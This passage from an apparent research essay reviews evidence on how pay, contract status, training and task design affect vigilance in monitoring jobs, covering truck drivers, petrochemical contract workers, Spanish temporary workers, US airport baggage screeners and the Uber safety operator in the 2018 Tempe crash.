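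s + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the cost of the total effort. Moving a unit of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one leaves C unchanged and adds α to the worker's pay. With any positive bonus, however small, it therefore pays to neglect the unmeasured task completely.

Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because work becomes unpleasant only after they have done a good deal of it. On a fixed wage they have no reason to favour the measured task over the unmeasured one, so they will divide their effort as the employer asks. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may therefore include no bonus. Real tasks compete for effort less completely than in this model, so a bonus would usually reduce effort on the unmeasured task without eliminating it. Someone who watches a machine and also answers messages might still watch less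 carefully if the employer paid for each answer. Paying people for the AI errors they catch would reward watching, but only if the employer can find out which errors occurred.

Most long-distance truck drivers in the United States are paid by the mile, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). This gives them a reason to cover as many miles as the legal limits on working hours allow. It may also encourage speeding, since a faster driver earns more per hour. Drivers are not paid directly for taking care, and many receive nothing for work done while parked. In *Paying for Safety*, a report to the US trucking regulator, Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo (2002) found that drivers did an average of 3.6 hours of unpaid work on a trip of about 900 miles.

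In an earlier US government study of 967 truck crashes, investigators judged that about 23 per cent of the trucks were travelling too fast for the conditions. The truck driver was tired in 13 per cent of cases, had not kept a proper lookout in an overlapping 13 per cent, and was inattentive in 8.5 per cent. These figures count conditions that were present, whether or not they caused the crash. Investigators attributed the main failure to the passenger vehicle's driver in 56 per cent of crashes between a truck and a passenger vehicle. Many crashes would therefore happen even if truck drivers were always perfectly attentive, which makes the results of the industry's best-known pay experiment look surprisingly large.

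### J.B. Hunt's pay rise

In the mid-1990s J.B. Hunt, one of the largest US trucking companies, had a driver turnover rate of 96 per cent and a poor safety record. On 25 February 1997 it raised drivers' wages by an average of 39.1 per cent. According to Land Line's *Higher truck driver pay linked to fewer crashes*, turnover and crashes both fell by half afterwards, and severe crashes fell by three-quarters.

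Besides raising wages, the company closed its training schools, began hiring experienced drivers, and promised to get drivers home within two weeks of a request. The average age of its drivers rose from 38.0 to 41.6, and the share who were unmarried fell from 54 to 44 per cent. A simple comparison of crash rates before and after the wage rise would not separate the effect of wages from the effects of these other changes.

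Belzer and colleagues therefore analysed individual records for 11,540 drivers over two 13-month periods, one before the rise and one after. They estimated each driver's chance of a crash in a given month, allowing for age, length of service, miles driven and several other characteristics. They also separated each driver's base pay, usually the rate at which Hunt had hired them, from any later increase.

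At the average, a 10 per cent higher base rate was associated with a 34 per cent lower chance of a crash, and a 10 per cent pay increase with only a 6 per cent lower chance. The base rate affects who takes the job as well as how they behave in it, so selection could explain much of the larger figure. The figure for pay increases is better evidence about incentives because it is based on drivers who were already in the job. But Belzer and colleagues caution that the drivers who received increases tended to be safer anyway.

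Drivers who got a raise received an average increase of 38 per cent. If each 10 per cent increase in pay reduced crashes by the estimated 6 per cent, a raise of that size would reduce them by between a fifth and a quarter, less than half the drop that Land Line reports for the whole company. This calculation is rough, because the researchers estimated the effect of base pay at the average and found that it was not constant, but it suggests that changes in the workforce and in the company's other practices accounted for much of the improvement.

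Experience is the hardest factor to separate from pay. For the period after the rise, the researchers knew how long each driver had driven before joining Hunt. At the average of 5.2 years, 10 per cent more experience was associated with a 49 per cent lower chance of a crash, a stronger association than for either measure of pay. In *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006) controlled for experience gained before and during the job and still found that drivers who had worked under the old wages and stayed under the new ones crashed less often. Higher pay also made drivers less likely to leave, but lower turnover reduced crashes only by keeping older, more experienced drivers at the company.

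Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the drivers' motivation mattered as well as their skills and experience. Their study is the best evidence here that a higher wage can make the same people more careful. It is far from proof, because the study did not include a similar company that left wages unchanged, and nobody measured where the drivers were looking or how alert they were. The drivers were also promised more time at home, which could have made them less tired.

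A shorter working week probably does not explain the result. In a separate survey, Belzer and colleagues found that weekly hours rose with the mileage rate up to a point and then fell, presumably because better-paid drivers could reach the income they wanted sooner. Drivers on 25 cents a mile worked about 60 hours, those on 31.4 cents worked 65, and those on 42.1 cents worked 51. Hunt's average rate rose from 26.2 cents, below the peak, to 33.6 cents, above it, so hours should have changed little if its drivers followed this pattern. Miles driven per month did stay almost the same, at 9,155 before the rise and 9,190 after it. The National Academies are more cautious about the pattern, saying that researchers have struggled to show convincingly where drivers begin to prefer rest to extra income.

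The apparent benefit of higher pay varies widely between study designs. When Belzer and colleagues compared more than 100 trucking companies, wages and benefits worth 10 per cent more went with 9.2 per cent fewer crashes. In their survey of drivers at truck stops, a 10 per cent higher mileage rate went with a fall in the yearly chance of a crash from 13.8 to 10.9 per cent, though the drivers reported their own crashes and the overall statistical model was not significant. In *Compensation and crash incidence*, Ryley and Belzer (2023) found that a higher mileage rate could go with more or fewer crashes, depending on starting pay. Reverse causation is also a problem in such comparisons, since drivers with long experience and clean records can command higher wages.

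Ryley and Belzer (2024), in *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance*, found that companies had fewer crashes where drivers earned more relative to the typical household income in the area where the company operates. The no-shirking condition predicts this, because a wage deters shirking only to the extent that it exceeds the worker's alternatives. But a job that pays well by local standards also attracts more applicants, so the company can choose better ones.

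A crash is also much easier to detect than a lapse of attention. Hunt would have learned of nearly every serious crash and known who was driving. A safety driver whose car almost never makes a mistake can look away for weeks without consequence, so the same pay rise would probably affect that driver's attention less.

### Contract workers in petrochemical plants

In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), then gave the John Gray Institute at Lamar University $1.3 million to study contract labour in the industry. The institute surveyed plant managers, 300 contracting firms, 600 direct employees and 600 contract workers, and examined nine plants in detail.

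Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991) gives the main results. Contract workers reported more injuries in 1989, but they also differed from direct employees in most other ways that could affect safety:

| | Direct employees | Contract workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 29 or under | 7% | 32% |
| Did not finish high school | 4% | 21% |
| Five years or less in the industry | 16% | 45% |
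| Less than a year with current employer | 4% | 18% |
| Had an injury that needed first aid | 16% | 20% |
| Had an injury that needed a doctor | 9% | 15% |
| Had an injury that led to lost time or light duty | 7% | 10% |

If the two groups of 600 people were simple random samples, only the gap in injuries that needed a doctor is clearly too large to be due to chance. Contract workers also earned less, received less safety training and did more of the dangerous work. They worked half of the hours in major renovation but only 9 per cent of the hours spent running the plant. The staff whose work most resembles supervising automation were therefore nearly all direct employees, so the survey cannot show how contract status would have affected them.

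The training that contract workers did receive was also less effective at preventing injuries. Rebitzer gave an explanation in a 1995 study of the industry, summarised in an undated overview by the Upjohn Institute, a US employment research centre. After an accident, lawyers for the injured worker often tried to prove that the plant was the real employer, because it had more money than the contractor. Plant managers left safety training to the contractors so that the plant would not look like the employer, and the contractors did it less well.

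If this is right, the problem was how plants organised the work around the contract, and higher pay or a more secure contract would not have been enough to fix it. One of the institute's case studies is consistent with this. *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) reports that the plant with the lowest injury rates gave contractors equal pay and training and supervised them closely. Because the plant did all three, we can't tell which one helped, and a well-run plant might have had few injuries anyway. *Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) also reports that the industry rejected the institute's criticism of its safety training.

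Plants also received poor feedback about contractors' injuries. Franklin Frazier of the US government's audit office told Congress in *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* (1991) that contractors recorded these injuries under their own firms, so official statistics often counted them in other industries, such as construction. In those statistics, petrochemical plants had fewer injuries that led to lost working days than the average for all industries. Contract workers also rarely took part in the plants' safety committees, where they could have reported hazards and near misses. A company that outsources the supervision of its machines could lose the same kind of information, even if the contractor's staff are as attentive as its own.

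In 2017 South Korea made firms legally responsible for the safety of contract workers as well as their own employees. *Outsourcing Workplace Safety* (Ha, 2021) compared firms on either side of the threshold at which the new rule applied and found that affected sites used 18.1 per cent fewer contract workers. Avoiding responsibility for safety therefore seems to have been one reason for using contractors. The sites did not hire enough direct employees to replace them, and their existing employees worked longer hours, which could have made them more tired. In the United States, a contract offers less protection from regulators than many companies believe. Jamil Fazilov, a corporate safety director quoted in Chemical Processing's *Who's Responsible When a Contractor Gets Killed?*, says that OSHA looks at who controls the hazard, whatever name is on the contract.

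### Fixed-term contracts in Spain

The effect of contract status was easier to isolate in Spain, where fixed-term and permanent jobs differed sharply in job security but had the same safety regulations. Nearly a third of the Spanish workforce had fixed-term contracts in 2000. Guadalupe (2003), in *The hidden costs of fixed term contracts*, used official accident records from 32 industries to test whether the contract itself made work more dangerous.

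Between 1989 and 1998 the average yearly accident rate was 11.6 per cent for fixed-term workers and about 4.5 per cent for permanent workers. When Guadalupe allowed for age, sex, length of service and industry, the estimated gap was still 7.2 percentage points. Allowing for age and length of service matters because inexperience could otherwise explain much of the gap. Ninety per cent of fixed-term workers had been in their jobs for less than a year, compared with 12 per cent of permanent workers, and 42 per cent were 25 or younger, compared with 10 per cent of permanent workers.

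Employers might also have put accident-prone people on temporary contracts, or temporary workers might have been more or less willing to report injuries. Guadalupe tried to remove these effects by using accidents on the way to work, for which Spanish workers received the same compensation as for accidents at work. She assumed that a temporary contract does not make the journey itself more dangerous, so if an industry's temporary workers were more accident-prone or readier to report injuries, they should also report more commuting accidents. After this adjustment, a fixed-term contract still added about 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident at work, roughly doubling it.

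The result depends heavily on the commuting data. Without them, the estimate from the same records was 3.8 points and could have been zero. The analysis also used industry averages instead of individual records. Amuedo-Dorantes, who studied Spanish workers in 1997, found almost no effect of contract type after controlling for working conditions. Guadalupe objects that this study did not address selection or reporting. Also, if temporary workers have more accidents because employers give them worse conditions, controlling for conditions removes part of the effect the study was trying to measure.

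Guadalupe suggests that the extra accidents happen because employers invest less in training people who will soon leave, and because temporary workers push themselves harder in the hope of staying. She does not attribute the accidents to inattention. Only about 7 per cent of fixed-term contracts became permanent in 1996, down from almost 20 per cent in 1987, so employers had little reason to train most of these workers for the long term. However, she had no direct measure of training or effort.

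Her explanation seems to contradict the no-shirking condition, in which a shorter job gives people less reason to make an effort. The two are compatible if employers decide whom to keep based on visible effort. About a third of Spanish fixed-term contracts led to another one, so many workers had a reason to make a good impression, which they could do by working fast and rarely taking time off. Holmström and Milgrom's model implies that this visible effort would partly replace care, which is harder for a manager to see. A temporary worker who supervises a machine might likewise respond quickly to every alert but spend less time looking for faults that trigger none, though none of these studies tested this.

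### Agency workers and outsourced cleaners

Comparing workers within one workplace avoids some of the differences between industries. The Upjohn Institute overview describes a study by Morris of a medium-sized factory in the American Midwest, where agency workers had two to three times the injury rate of permanent workers doing similar tasks. The true gap may have been wider, because some agency workers did not report injuries for fear of losing their jobs. Agency workers blamed insecurity and a lack of training, while managers said they had provided the training.

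Fear of dismissal matters in the supervision of automation because employers need workers to admit when they missed something. A worker who expects to be fired for one mistake has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide a near miss that would have revealed a fault in the machine. An efficiency wage could strengthen both incentives, since it gives the worker more to lose.

Most of these studies count injuries to the workers, who have a strong personal reason to avoid them. When someone supervises a car or an X-ray machine, other people bear much of the harm from a mistake. The closest parallel in the overview is a 2017 study of hospital cleaners by Litwin, Avgar and Becker. They found that outsourcing led to more infections among patients, and that the outsourced cleaners felt cut off from the hospital and its other staff. An infection, like a missed threat at an airport, harms someone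 else and may be impossible to trace to one person's lapse. The Upjohn Institute attributes the problem to poor training, but isolation could also have contributed, because a cleaner who rarely talks to nurses may never learn which rooms need the most care.

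## Airport baggage screeners before and after the United States made them federal employees

An airport screener looks at X-ray images of bags and decides whether each bag can go through or needs a search by hand. Newer machines draw boxes around suspicious shapes, and the screener judges whether the marked items are dangerous. Real threats are extremely rare. According to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, American screeners found 1,570 firearms in 1999 while checking more than 2 million passengers a day. That is about one gun for every 465,000 passengers, so a screener who let every bag through would almost always be right.

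Private contractors employed most airport baggage screeners until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress then created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over screening at nearly every commercial airport, and in 2023 the TSA gave its officers a large pay rise. These changes are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how pay and employer affect performance in a monitoring job. They are hard to study mainly because the government keeps most of its detection data secret.

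### The contractors' screeners

Before 2001 the airlines were responsible for screening, and most of them hired security companies to do it. GAO counted almost 100 such companies, with an estimated 18,000 screeners. At many of the largest airports, some companies started screeners at $6 an hour or less, and a few paid the minimum wage of $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 an hour while a fast-food restaurant in the same building started its staff at $7. The screeners' pay there was the opposite of an efficiency wage, because a screener who lost the job could earn more at the restaurant.

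Few screeners stayed in the job long. Between May 1998 and April 1999, turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 per cent, ranging from 37 per cent in Honolulu to 416 per cent in St Louis. One airport trained 993 screeners in about a year, and 142 of them still worked there at the end. An earlier study that GAO cites found that about 90 per cent of the screeners at any given checkpoint had less than six months' experience.

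The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then oversaw aviation security, tested these screeners by sending agents through checkpoints with hidden test objects. Screeners missed 13 per cent of the objects in 1978 and about 20 per cent in 1987. A task force in 1979 and GAO in 1987 blamed turnover, low pay and poor training. FAA researchers also pointed to monotony, distractions, and companies hiring people with little aptitude for the work. When a screener missed a standard test object, the FAA could fine the airline up to $11,000, even though the airline usually did not employ the screener.

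GAO also visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Screener turnover there was about 50 per cent a year or less, and screeners in Belgium earned the equivalent of about $14 an hour. In a joint test with the FAA, screeners from one of the five countries detected objects at more than twice the American rate. Most of these countries also trained their screeners for longer and certified each one individually, so the gap may have little to do with wages. Direct government employment is unlikely to explain the gap, because the five countries also commonly used security companies. Those companies answered to the government or the airport rather than to airlines, which had an interest in keeping flights on time.

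### Federal employment

By 2004 the TSA employed the screeners at all but five commercial airports, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* testimony (2004). Training roughly doubled from the 12 hours in a classroom and 40 on the job that the FAA had required. The law requires TSA officers to complete at least 40 hours in a classroom and 60 on the job, and to pass certification tests before they screen anyone (GAO, 2016).

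Screeners' pay improved less than their new federal status might suggest. Federal Times' *Tens of thousands of TSA workers get largest pay raise in decades* (2023) reports that in the years before the 2023 raise, they earned nearly a third less than people in similar positions elsewhere in the government. They also lacked full collective bargaining rights. Government Executive's *One in four TSA screeners quits within six months* describes an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department. The inspector general blamed the departures on low pay and limited prospects, and concluded that the turnover had harmed security.

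Even so, far more screeners stayed under the TSA than under the contractors. TSA's *Transportation Security Administration Implements New Compensation Plan* (2023) reports attrition of 18 per cent in the 2019 financial year, about a seventh of the average that GAO found at large airports two decades earlier. The two figures cover different sets of airports and may count departures differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. TSA checkpoints would therefore have had many more experienced screeners.

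### Covert tests

In covert tests, investigators try to get weapons or fake bombs through a checkpoint. The published and leaked results seem to show that more experienced and better-trained screeners miss more, although they should miss less. The table combines GAO's early figures with later ones from Police Magazine (2007), The Washington Times (2015) and Fortune (2017).

| Year | Employer | What testers tried to get through | Share missed |
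|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Mostly contractors | Standard objects in carry-on bags | 13% |
| 1987 | Mostly contractors | Standard objects | About 20% |
| 2006 | TSA (Los Angeles) | Fake bombs and bomb parts | 75% of 70 tests |
| 2006 | TSA (Chicago O'Hare) | Fake bombs and bomb parts | 60% of 75 tests |
| 2015 | TSA | Mock explosives and weapons | 95% (leaked) |
| 2017 | TSA | Mock knives, guns and explosives | About 80% (leaked) |

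The early tests used standard objects such as guns, which are much easier to see than the parts of a bomb. Detection rates therefore depend on which objects are used. If screeners detect 90 per cent of standard objects and 40 per cent of simulated bombs, a test with equal numbers of each will give a detection rate of 65 per cent, and a test with four standard objects for every bomb will give 80 per cent. GAO found that in 1999 the FAA had used more standard objects and fewer bombs than the year before, combined the results, and reported progress when there had been none. The FAA had also stopped publishing test results in 1997, so there is no official figure for the contractors' last years to compare with the TSA's.

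The 2015 result is the most famous and probably the least relevant to watching a screen. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), the aim was to test body scanners, the software that marks suspicious areas on an outline of the passenger, and the officers who follow up those marks. An officer cannot investigate something the scanner failed to mark. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a psychology paper, nevertheless gives 95 per cent as a miss rate for baggage screeners. John Roth, the inspector general, blamed the 2015 failures on technology and procedures as well as human error. His former office (2019) gave the same three causes for the failures it found at 20 airports in 2017.

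Roth (2015) told the Senate that the human error was often a simple failure to follow protocol, so some of it was not inattention. Management may have encouraged this. The national security blog emptywheel concluded from testimony by Peter Neffenger, the TSA's head, that the agency had been stressing the speed of screening over security. Supervisors can see a queue but rarely learn of a missed weapon, so officers had a reason to hurry that neither their pay nor their federal status removed.

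Even a reliable series of tests could not isolate the effect of pay, because the government changed the employer, wage, training and supervision within about a year and introduced new machines and procedures over the following years. The September 11 attacks must also have changed how seriously screeners and passengers took the job.

### Airports that kept contractors

Some American airports still use private screeners under TSA supervision, in what is now called the Screening Partnership Program. Comparing these screeners with federal ones is cleaner than a before-and-after comparison because both groups work in the same period under the same rules. The 2001 law requires contractors to give their screeners at least the same pay and benefits as federal officers. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the employer when pay is roughly equal, and it cannot show what would happen if contractors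 paid as little as they did in the 1990s.

FEDweek reports that GAO found the TSA's first comparison of private and federal screeners too limited in design to support decisions, and told the agency to run statistical tests on the differences in performance. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) then made its own comparison. One measure was how often screeners detected threats that software had projected onto their X-ray screens. Airports with private screeners beat the average for their airport category in about half of the instances, according to Defense Daily.

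A result close to half could mean that the employer made no difference, or that some contractors were much better than the TSA and others much worse. Airports apply to join the programme, so those with private screeners may differ from the rest in ways that affect detection. At the time of the report, the TSA was not tracking private screeners' performance separately from federal screeners', although GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2014) says that the TSA had since developed a way to do so.

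The contractors also had little room to organise the work differently, as GAO had complained in 2004. The two workforces had similar pay and the same procedures, and they performed about equally well, which suggests that who employs the screeners matters little by itself. This fits the evidence from petrochemical plants, where training seemed to matter more than contract status.

### The 2023 pay rise

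On 2 July 2023 the TSA moved its staff onto a pay scale in line with the rest of the federal government. According to the TSA, officers' pay rose by an average of 26 per cent, and by up to 40 per cent for some. Unlike federalisation, this reform raised pay without changing the employer, although it also widened bargaining rights.

Officer attrition fell from 17.1 per cent in 2022 to 12.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.6 per cent for the first part of 2024, according to TSA's *One year later*. By 27 July 2023, less than four weeks after the new pay scale took effect, the TSA was already announcing that attrition had fallen by 61 per cent since the previous October. Officers may have stayed because Congress had approved the money in December 2022 and they knew the raise was coming. But Americans in general were also quitting their jobs less often in 2023 than in 2022, when employers had been unusually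 short of staff, so the raise probably explains much of the fall but not necessarily all of it.

Morale improved only a little. FEDagent's *TSA Needs to Tackle Root Causes of Employee Unease* reports that the agency's employee engagement score rose four points in 2023. GAO found that the TSA had not identified the root causes of officers' dissatisfaction with communication and work-life balance.

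Congress failed to fund the DHS from 14 February 2026, and about 50,000 officers temporarily had to work without pay. CBS News' *TSA absences double during shutdown, 300 officers quit* reports that unscheduled absences rose from about 2 per cent to an average of 6 per cent, and that 305 employees left by 9 March. At Houston's Hobby Airport, 53 per cent of officers failed to come in on one day. New recruits need four to six months of training before they can work alone. Pay therefore affects whether officers are present to watch the screen, and a shortage of staff leads to either longer queues or faster checks.

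It is unknown whether higher pay made officers notice more. After the raise, the inspector general sent undercover investigators to test checkpoints and issued a final report on 1 November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the report identified serious vulnerabilities, but the department classified a key finding as top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them in the TSA's leadership. One of the investigators' concerns was a new policy that let passengers keep their shoes on, so the results may reflect that policy more than pay.

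Officers' working conditions are changing again. *TSA took away its officers' chairs. The union isn't sitting quietly* (Newhouse, 2026) describes several steps by the Trump administration to weaken their bargaining rights. *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous Past* (Wimbish, 2026) says the administration also wants to return screening to private companies. Privatization could provide a second natural experiment, but only if the government published comparable detection rates from before and after the change.

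### How rarity affects detection

Whoever employs them, screeners look for things that are almost never there, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In a later version with simulated X-rays of luggage, people missed 20 per cent of targets when half the bags held one and 46 per cent when 2 per cent did. False alarms fell as targets became rarer and sensitivity hardly changed, so people had mainly adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

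A stricter criterion is a sensible response to rarity if all mistakes are equally bad. Let p be the share of bags that hold a threat, and suppose that a miss costs the screener M times as much as a false alarm. The criterion that minimises the total cost is then

c = ln[(1 − p)/(pM)] / d′

If half the bags hold threats, a screener with a sensitivity of 2 who treats both mistakes as equally bad (M = 1) has a c of 0 and catches 84 per cent of the threats. If only 2 per cent of bags hold threats, c rises to 1.95 and the screener catches 17 per cent. To bring c back to 0, the screener would have to treat a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. At the rate of one gun for every 465,000 passengers, that ratio would have to be about 465,000. Wolfe's volunteers shifted their criterion much less than this calculation implies, so an employer would not need such extreme penalties. But the formula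 explains why an ordinary bonus for catching threats would do little when threats are so rare.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports an experiment in which people detected rare targets more quickly and accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when all targets were worth the same. When reward and rarity conflicted, however, rarity had the stronger influence.

Professional screeners also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new TSA officers as part of their final evaluation after training. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5 per cent of bags held a threat and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags held a threat, and officers learned after each bag whether they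 had been right. The fifth was like the first three. Officers detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth block, and they also did better in the fifth than in the first three. Because they were being evaluated, the officers had every reason to try hard, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the extra misses when threats were rare. However, they were new to the job, and the experiment did not measure how long the benefit of the fourth block lasted.

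People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too soon. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that searchers look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forced delays and working in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms.

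The rarity of each type of threat seems to matter separately from how often screeners find any forbidden item. Medical Xpress (2013) describes an analysis of more than 20 million bag searches in a smartphone game called Airport Scanner. Half the bags held a forbidden item, yet players caught the 30 rarest items only 27 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches. Screeners who often find water bottles may likewise be no better prepared to find a bomb. However, the players were amateurs and may not have known what the rarest items looked like.

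### How long a screener can watch

European rules let screeners examine X-ray images for 20 minutes before a break or a different task. American officers work at the screen for 30 minutes and then spend about an hour away from it. Neither limit has clear support in research on screening. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, could not establish where the American limit came from, though people often cite the research that began with Mackworth's clock as its source.

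Speed and colleagues doubt that the clock is a good model for baggage screening. A double jump on the clock lasted only an instant, so anyone who looked away missed it. A bag stays on the screen until the officer moves the belt, which the officer can also stop or reverse. Officers also break up the search by asking colleagues for advice or sending a bag for inspection. A safety driver in a self-driving car has none of this control, so findings about baggage screening may be too optimistic for driving.

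Experiments with simulated bags have given mixed results. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), certified screeners examined 1,000 images over four hours. Both detections and false alarms fell after the first hour while sensitivity stayed the same, which suggests that screeners needed more evidence before reporting a threat. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no drop in performance over 60 minutes, with or without a ten-minute break after every 20, although the breaks reduced distress.

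The best evidence comes from a working airport, where Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, randomly assigned screeners to two groups for four months. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes, stopping earlier if they felt tired, and the other screened for about 20 minutes. The analysis included 22 people in the first group and 19 in the second, who together examined more than 430,000 images. The researchers measured detection with projected threats.

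The first group averaged 35 minutes a session and detected 85.5 per cent of the projected threats, while the second detected 85.7 per cent. In the longer sessions, detection declined when images came quickly but not when they came at a low or average rate. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern at another airport. When screeners there handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30.

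As sessions went on, Buser's screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. The researchers think that people save effort by speeding up and reporting less, especially when they are busy. If so, the decline is partly due to pace, which managers can slow by adding staff or accepting longer queues. But hurrying may also make screeners appear busier, because the researchers measured how busy people were by the number of images they examined per minute. A screener who hurries will get through more images and miss more threats.

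Most screeners in the longer sessions said the work became difficult after 30 to 40 minutes, and on average they considered about 32 minutes ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could allow 30 to 40 minutes if other studies confirm their results, including at busy checkpoints. The screeners they studied worked in a quiet room away from passengers and could stop when they liked. Tired people probably ended their sessions early, so the later minutes of long sessions came disproportionately from people who still felt fresh. A fixed shift of 40 minutes might therefore produce a larger decline.

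Differences between individual screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and the date combined. Selecting and training screeners may therefore improve detection more than changing session length. Speed and colleagues later tested about 200 TSA officers for two hours without a break. Their results could have settled the question for American airports, but they could not publish them.

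### Threat image projection

Buser's experiment was possible because X-ray machines can test screeners during their ordinary work. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe the technique in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The machine stores X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs, and its software occasionally merges one into the image of a real passenger's bag, at a random position. The screener then has a limited time to respond. If the screener reports a threat, the software records a hit and displays a message saying that the image was a test. If the screener lets the bag through or runs out of time, the software records a miss and displays a message saying so. If the screener reports a threat in a bag that contains no projected image, a different message appears and someone has to search the bag, because the threat may be real.

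In Hofer and Schwaninger's study of carry-on bags, the software altered about one image in 50. The rate was similar at the airport in Buser's study, and her figures imply that a screener saw a test image roughly every six to eight minutes. An inattentive screener would therefore be found out within the session. Projection also increases how many threats screeners see and gives them immediate feedback, both of which helped the new TSA officers in Wolfe's experiment.

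Hofer and Schwaninger's results suggest that a bonus based on screeners' individual detection scores would depend largely on luck. They followed 333 screeners of carry-on bags for seven months and compared each person's hit rate on even days with their rate on odd days. The correlation was 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for all seven. Psychologists estimate the reliability of a whole score from the correlation r between its halves as 2r/(1 + r), which gives 0.32 for one month and 0.50 for seven. About two-thirds of the differences between screeners' monthly scores would therefore be due to chance. Reliability was low because nearly everyone caught nearly all of the threat images, which left little real difference to measure, and because a gun is much harder to see in a full suitcase than in a half-empty one.

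Scores were far more reliable for 74 screeners of checked luggage, with a correlation of 0.70 after a month. Their software used harder threats and showed complete images of prepared bags, so the same bomb always appeared among the same objects. Half of these bags contained no threat, which let the researchers count false alarms. They could not count false alarms accurately for carry-on bags, and the share of ordinary bags that screeners flagged ranged from 0 to 19 per cent. A bonus for hits alone would reward screeners for flagging more bags, even if they were no better at recognising threats.

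Employers can use the results for training instead, if they collect them. GAO found in 2016 that the TSA's data on assessments of its X-ray operators were incomplete, and recommended that the agency analyse the data nationally to improve performance.

It is harder to measure how much projection helps screeners find real threats, because real threats are so rare. Screeners may also learn to tell projected threats from real ones. CREST, a British centre for security research, warns that projected images may not yet look real enough to make people expect more threats. The evidence from medicine is not encouraging either. In a simulation of breast cancer screening described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting extra cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

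## The Uber test driver in the 2018 Tempe crash

Uber filmed the operators who supervised its experimental self-driving cars. Managers could have used the recordings to check whether operators were paying attention, but they rarely watched them. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

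The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its conclusions 20 months after the crash. Its documents describe the operator's shifts, duties, bonus and supervision in detail, so they are good evidence of how Uber designed the job, but they contain little about pay.

### The job

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, hired Rafaela Vasquez in June 2017. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, she had mainly worked moderating online content, and left her previous job because she wanted full-time work. She had also driven part-time for Uber's ride service, which treats its drivers as independent contractors. As a test operator, she was an hourly employee, and Uber was her only employer. Wired's *Uber's Self-Driving Car Saw the Woman It Killed, Report Says* puts operators'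 pay at about $24 an hour. Operators' training included a briefing on company benefits.

The Tempe centre had 254 operators, 16 supervisors and 40 cars. Most teams worked shifts of eight and a half hours, but Vasquez had asked to join one that worked from 4 p.m. to 2.30 a.m., Friday to Monday. These shifts included a half-hour break and two ten-minute breaks. Uber required operators to take a break after four and a half hours of driving and recommended one every two and a half hours. American airport screeners, by comparison, leave the X-ray screen after 30 minutes.

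Operators had to watch both the road and the car's behaviour, with their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. They also had to report unusual events on a tablet. They had trained for this for three weeks, partly on a closed course where motorised dummies simulated pedestrians, including some crossing away from a crosswalk.

Much of the work was repetitive. Vasquez had driven the same 11.2-mile loop through Tempe 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Ian Bennett, a former operator in Pittsburgh quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, said it was hard to stay fully vigilant after months in which "nothing crazy happens with the car", an effect known as automation complacency. In *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, a former Uber engineer told Business Insider that the operators felt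 they were driving in circles and that their feedback changed nothing.

Uber had never disciplined Vasquez, no colleague had reported her, and she had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the bonus on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A supervisor could judge all three from briefings and reports, without knowing where she looked while the car was moving.

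### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined, every test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other sat beside the driver with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and recorded anything unusual the car did or encountered. This person also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the operations centre. Vasquez trained for both positions.

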